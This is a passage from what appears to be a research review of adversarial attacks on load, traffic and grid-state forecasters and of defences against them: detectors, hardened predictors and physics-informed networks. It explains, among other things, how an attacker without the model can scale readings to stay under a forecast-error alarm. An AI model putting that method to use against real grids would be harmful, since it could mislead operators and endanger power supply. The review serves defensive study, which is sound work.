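| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1.98 |
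| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.46 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.77 | 3.14 | 9.85 | 7.14 |

A designer can use this to reject forecasters with $g$ above 1, but cannot push $g$ far below 1 without making the forecasts worse. Demand follows a daily cycle that does not die away, and a linear model can continue such a cycle only with eigenvalues of magnitude 1. A strongly damped forecaster would reduce the effect of the false reading, but it would also fail to predict the evening peak.

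Anand and Pappas checked the analysis with linear predictors of a noisy sine wave. The error under attack rose with both the forecast horizon and the number of past readings. But the relevant eigenvalues were within 0.3 per cent of 1 in the horizon experiment, and the encoder's were below 1 in the experiment on past readings, so neither clearly tests the exponential growth. The bound also assumes an attack of fixed size and leaves out the detector, so it describes how sensitive a forecaster is rather than how much an undetected attacker can achieve.

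### Attacks without access to the forecaster

The training loop assumes an attacker who can compute the forecaster's gradients, but other attackers can succeed with less access. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who can only query a load forecaster, and finds that the corrupted forecasts can make an operator's plan for restoring power after an outage unworkable. Anand and Pappas consider an attacker who cannot make queries either.

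With most good forecasters, if all recent readings are 10 per cent higher, the forecast will be roughly 10 per cent higher too. An attacker can therefore scale the whole series by one factor and predict the effect without seeing the model. Anand and Pappas's method relies on this property, and they derive how large the factor can be before the forecast error reaches the forecast-error detector's threshold.

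The attacker still needs the recent readings, the alarm threshold and the true future demand, or good estimates of them. The calculation also has a solution only if the threshold is high enough. With the value that Anand and Pappas used for how closely forecasts follow the true pattern, it has to be at least 14 per cent of the size of the true demand. A lower threshold would rule out this particular calculation but cause more false alarms.

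The table compares this method with the gradient attack, both against the original forecasters and the forecast-error detector.

| Data | Clean error | Gradient attack | Attack without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 | 0.0692 | 0.2607 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

Anand and Pappas summarise the advantage as at least 33 per cent more error than a gradient attack with a small step size. On the electricity data, the two methods caused errors in a similar range. On the river-flow data, the error under the gradient attack is lower than the error without an attack, so the two figures may come from different test samples and need some caution.

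An attacker who knows the model can do anything that an attacker without it can do. If the attack without the model causes more than twice the error of the gradient attack on the births data, the gradient search must have missed most of the possible damage. For traffic, the threshold of 1 allows a mean error of up to 0.29, by the same reasoning as for electricity. The attack without the model reached 90 per cent of that limit, and the gradient attack reached 24 per cent.

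This matters for the retrained forecasters because their training examples came from the same kind of gradient search. Anand and Pappas do not report how these forecasters perform when an attacker scales the readings. Until someone tests that, the small gains in the earlier table have been shown only against a weak attacker.

Anand and Pappas see a tension between forecasting well and resisting attack. Spacetime forecasts well partly because it behaves almost linearly near any given input, but this also lets the attacker predict its response. Forecasters other than state-space models probably face the same tension. A forecaster that ignored a general rise in demand would resist the attack but fail in a heatwave. Checking the readings against something the attacker does not control, such as a separate meter at the substation, would avoid this trade-off.

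### Combining a detector with a hardened predictor

In earlier work, *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) trained a network to forecast the next day's average demand from a week of hourly readings. To harden it, they included simple manipulations, such as readings multiplied by a constant, in some of the training data. The hardened networks did better than the original under strong attacks, including kinds they had not trained on, but the error on clean data rose from 7.6 per cent to just under 10 per cent.

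Tang and colleagues suggest switching to the hardened forecaster only after an alarm. If false alarms affect 5 per cent of days, this would raise the average clean error only from 7.6 to about 7.7 per cent. The switch helps with recovery after detected attacks, but an undetected attack raises no alarm, so the hardened forecaster would stay off. Protection against undetected attacks therefore has to run all the time, as it does in Anand and Pappas's design.

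A design from July 2026 replaces the switch with a continuous signal. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, studies attackers who falsify a few road sensors so that the readings look like a real traffic jam. Zhang first hardens a forecaster against these attacks and freezes it. A detector then gives each sensor a suspicion score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on how well its reading $X$ fits those of its neighbours and its own recent past. A small network, the adapter, passes this evidence on to the forecaster by adjusting the input:

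$$X_{\text{aug}} = X + \text{adapter}(X, s, PX, r).$$

$PX$ is the average of the neighbouring sensors, and $r$ stands for the differences between each reading and those upstream and downstream. Zhang trains the detector and the adapter together on new attacks computed through the whole system. The training penalises wrong suspicion scores and forecast errors on both clean and attacked data, so forecast errors directly affect what the detector learns.

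In one example, the attacker lowered the reported speed on a five-sensor stretch of freeway from 68.7 to 58.6 miles per hour. The unprotected forecaster predicted 31 miles per hour, the hardened forecaster 53.9, and the full system 60.3. The true speed was 68.1.

Zhang tested five forecasters on three road networks. In 13 of the 15 cases, the full system had a lower error on the attacked stretch than the hardened forecaster alone, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Its advantage usually grew when the attack covered more sensors than in training. Hardening against a different kind of attack, with a fixed limit on its size, barely helped here and sometimes increased the error.

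The evidence for the defence is weaker against stronger attacks. For one forecaster, the error was 14.2 with hardening alone and 11.9 with the full system. When the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion scores low, the full system's error rose to 13.6, which removed most of its advantage. In a separate test, the error rose steadily from 5.1 to 23.8 as the attack search went from 10 to 80 steps. Zhang takes this as a sign that the defence does not merely confuse the search. It also means that the main comparison, which used 40 steps, stopped before the attack reached full strength.

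Shi and colleagues likewise leave the forecaster frozen and train the detector, rewarding it for the forecast error it avoids by rejecting an attacked input and penalising it for misses, false alarms and computing time. Repairing the rejected inputs cut the attack's effect on the forecast by 39 to 89 per cent for one large pre-trained forecaster, but by only 9 to 45 per cent for another. Both attack methods in these tests targeted the forecaster and were not designed to evade the detector.

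None of these designs trains the forecaster and the detector together. *ARTA* (2026) trains a detector jointly with a generator of attacks, but has no predictor to protect. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains both parts together, for a classifier that can decline to answer. One reason it gives is that adversarial training can make a classifier more accurate under attack while making its uncertainty score worse at identifying the inputs the classifier gets wrong. An operator who hardens a predictor should therefore retest any detector that relies on its output.

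### Alternatives to training on attacks

A predictor may not need training on attacks if it has learned enough about the physical system. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the voltages and angles of a 118-node power grid. The researchers trained it only on clean data and penalised estimates that violate the power-flow equations. During training, the network also learned how much weight to give the physics relative to the data.

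They tested it on false data that satisfied the power-flow equations and kept the residuals below their normal maximum. Its average error was 55 per cent lower than that of a similar network with fixed weights. They do not report the errors on clean data, so some of this improvement may come from a generally better estimator.

The attacks also aimed to move the grid's apparent state as far as possible, not to maximise the network's error. When Falas and colleagues added a condition that made the attacks harder to detect, the network's error rose by 71 per cent. An extra condition cannot raise the error if it is already at its maximum, so the original attacks were evidently not the worst possible for the network.

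The other option is to narrow the range of attacks that go undetected, so that the predictor has fewer to withstand. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) add a second detector to a conventional one. It uses TimesFM, a pre-trained forecasting model from Google that needs no training on the plant, and raises an alarm when the readings differ too much from its predictions. After an alarm, the predictions can also replace the suspect readings.

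In a small simulation of a mass on a spring, an attacker who evaded only the conventional detector shifted the estimated state by 0.637. An attacker who also had to evade a second detector shifted it by 0.007, 91 times less. That attacker could only query the second detector, and the search ran for 20 rounds in each of ten trials. The gradient search missed so much on the births data that a stronger search might well recover part of the difference here.
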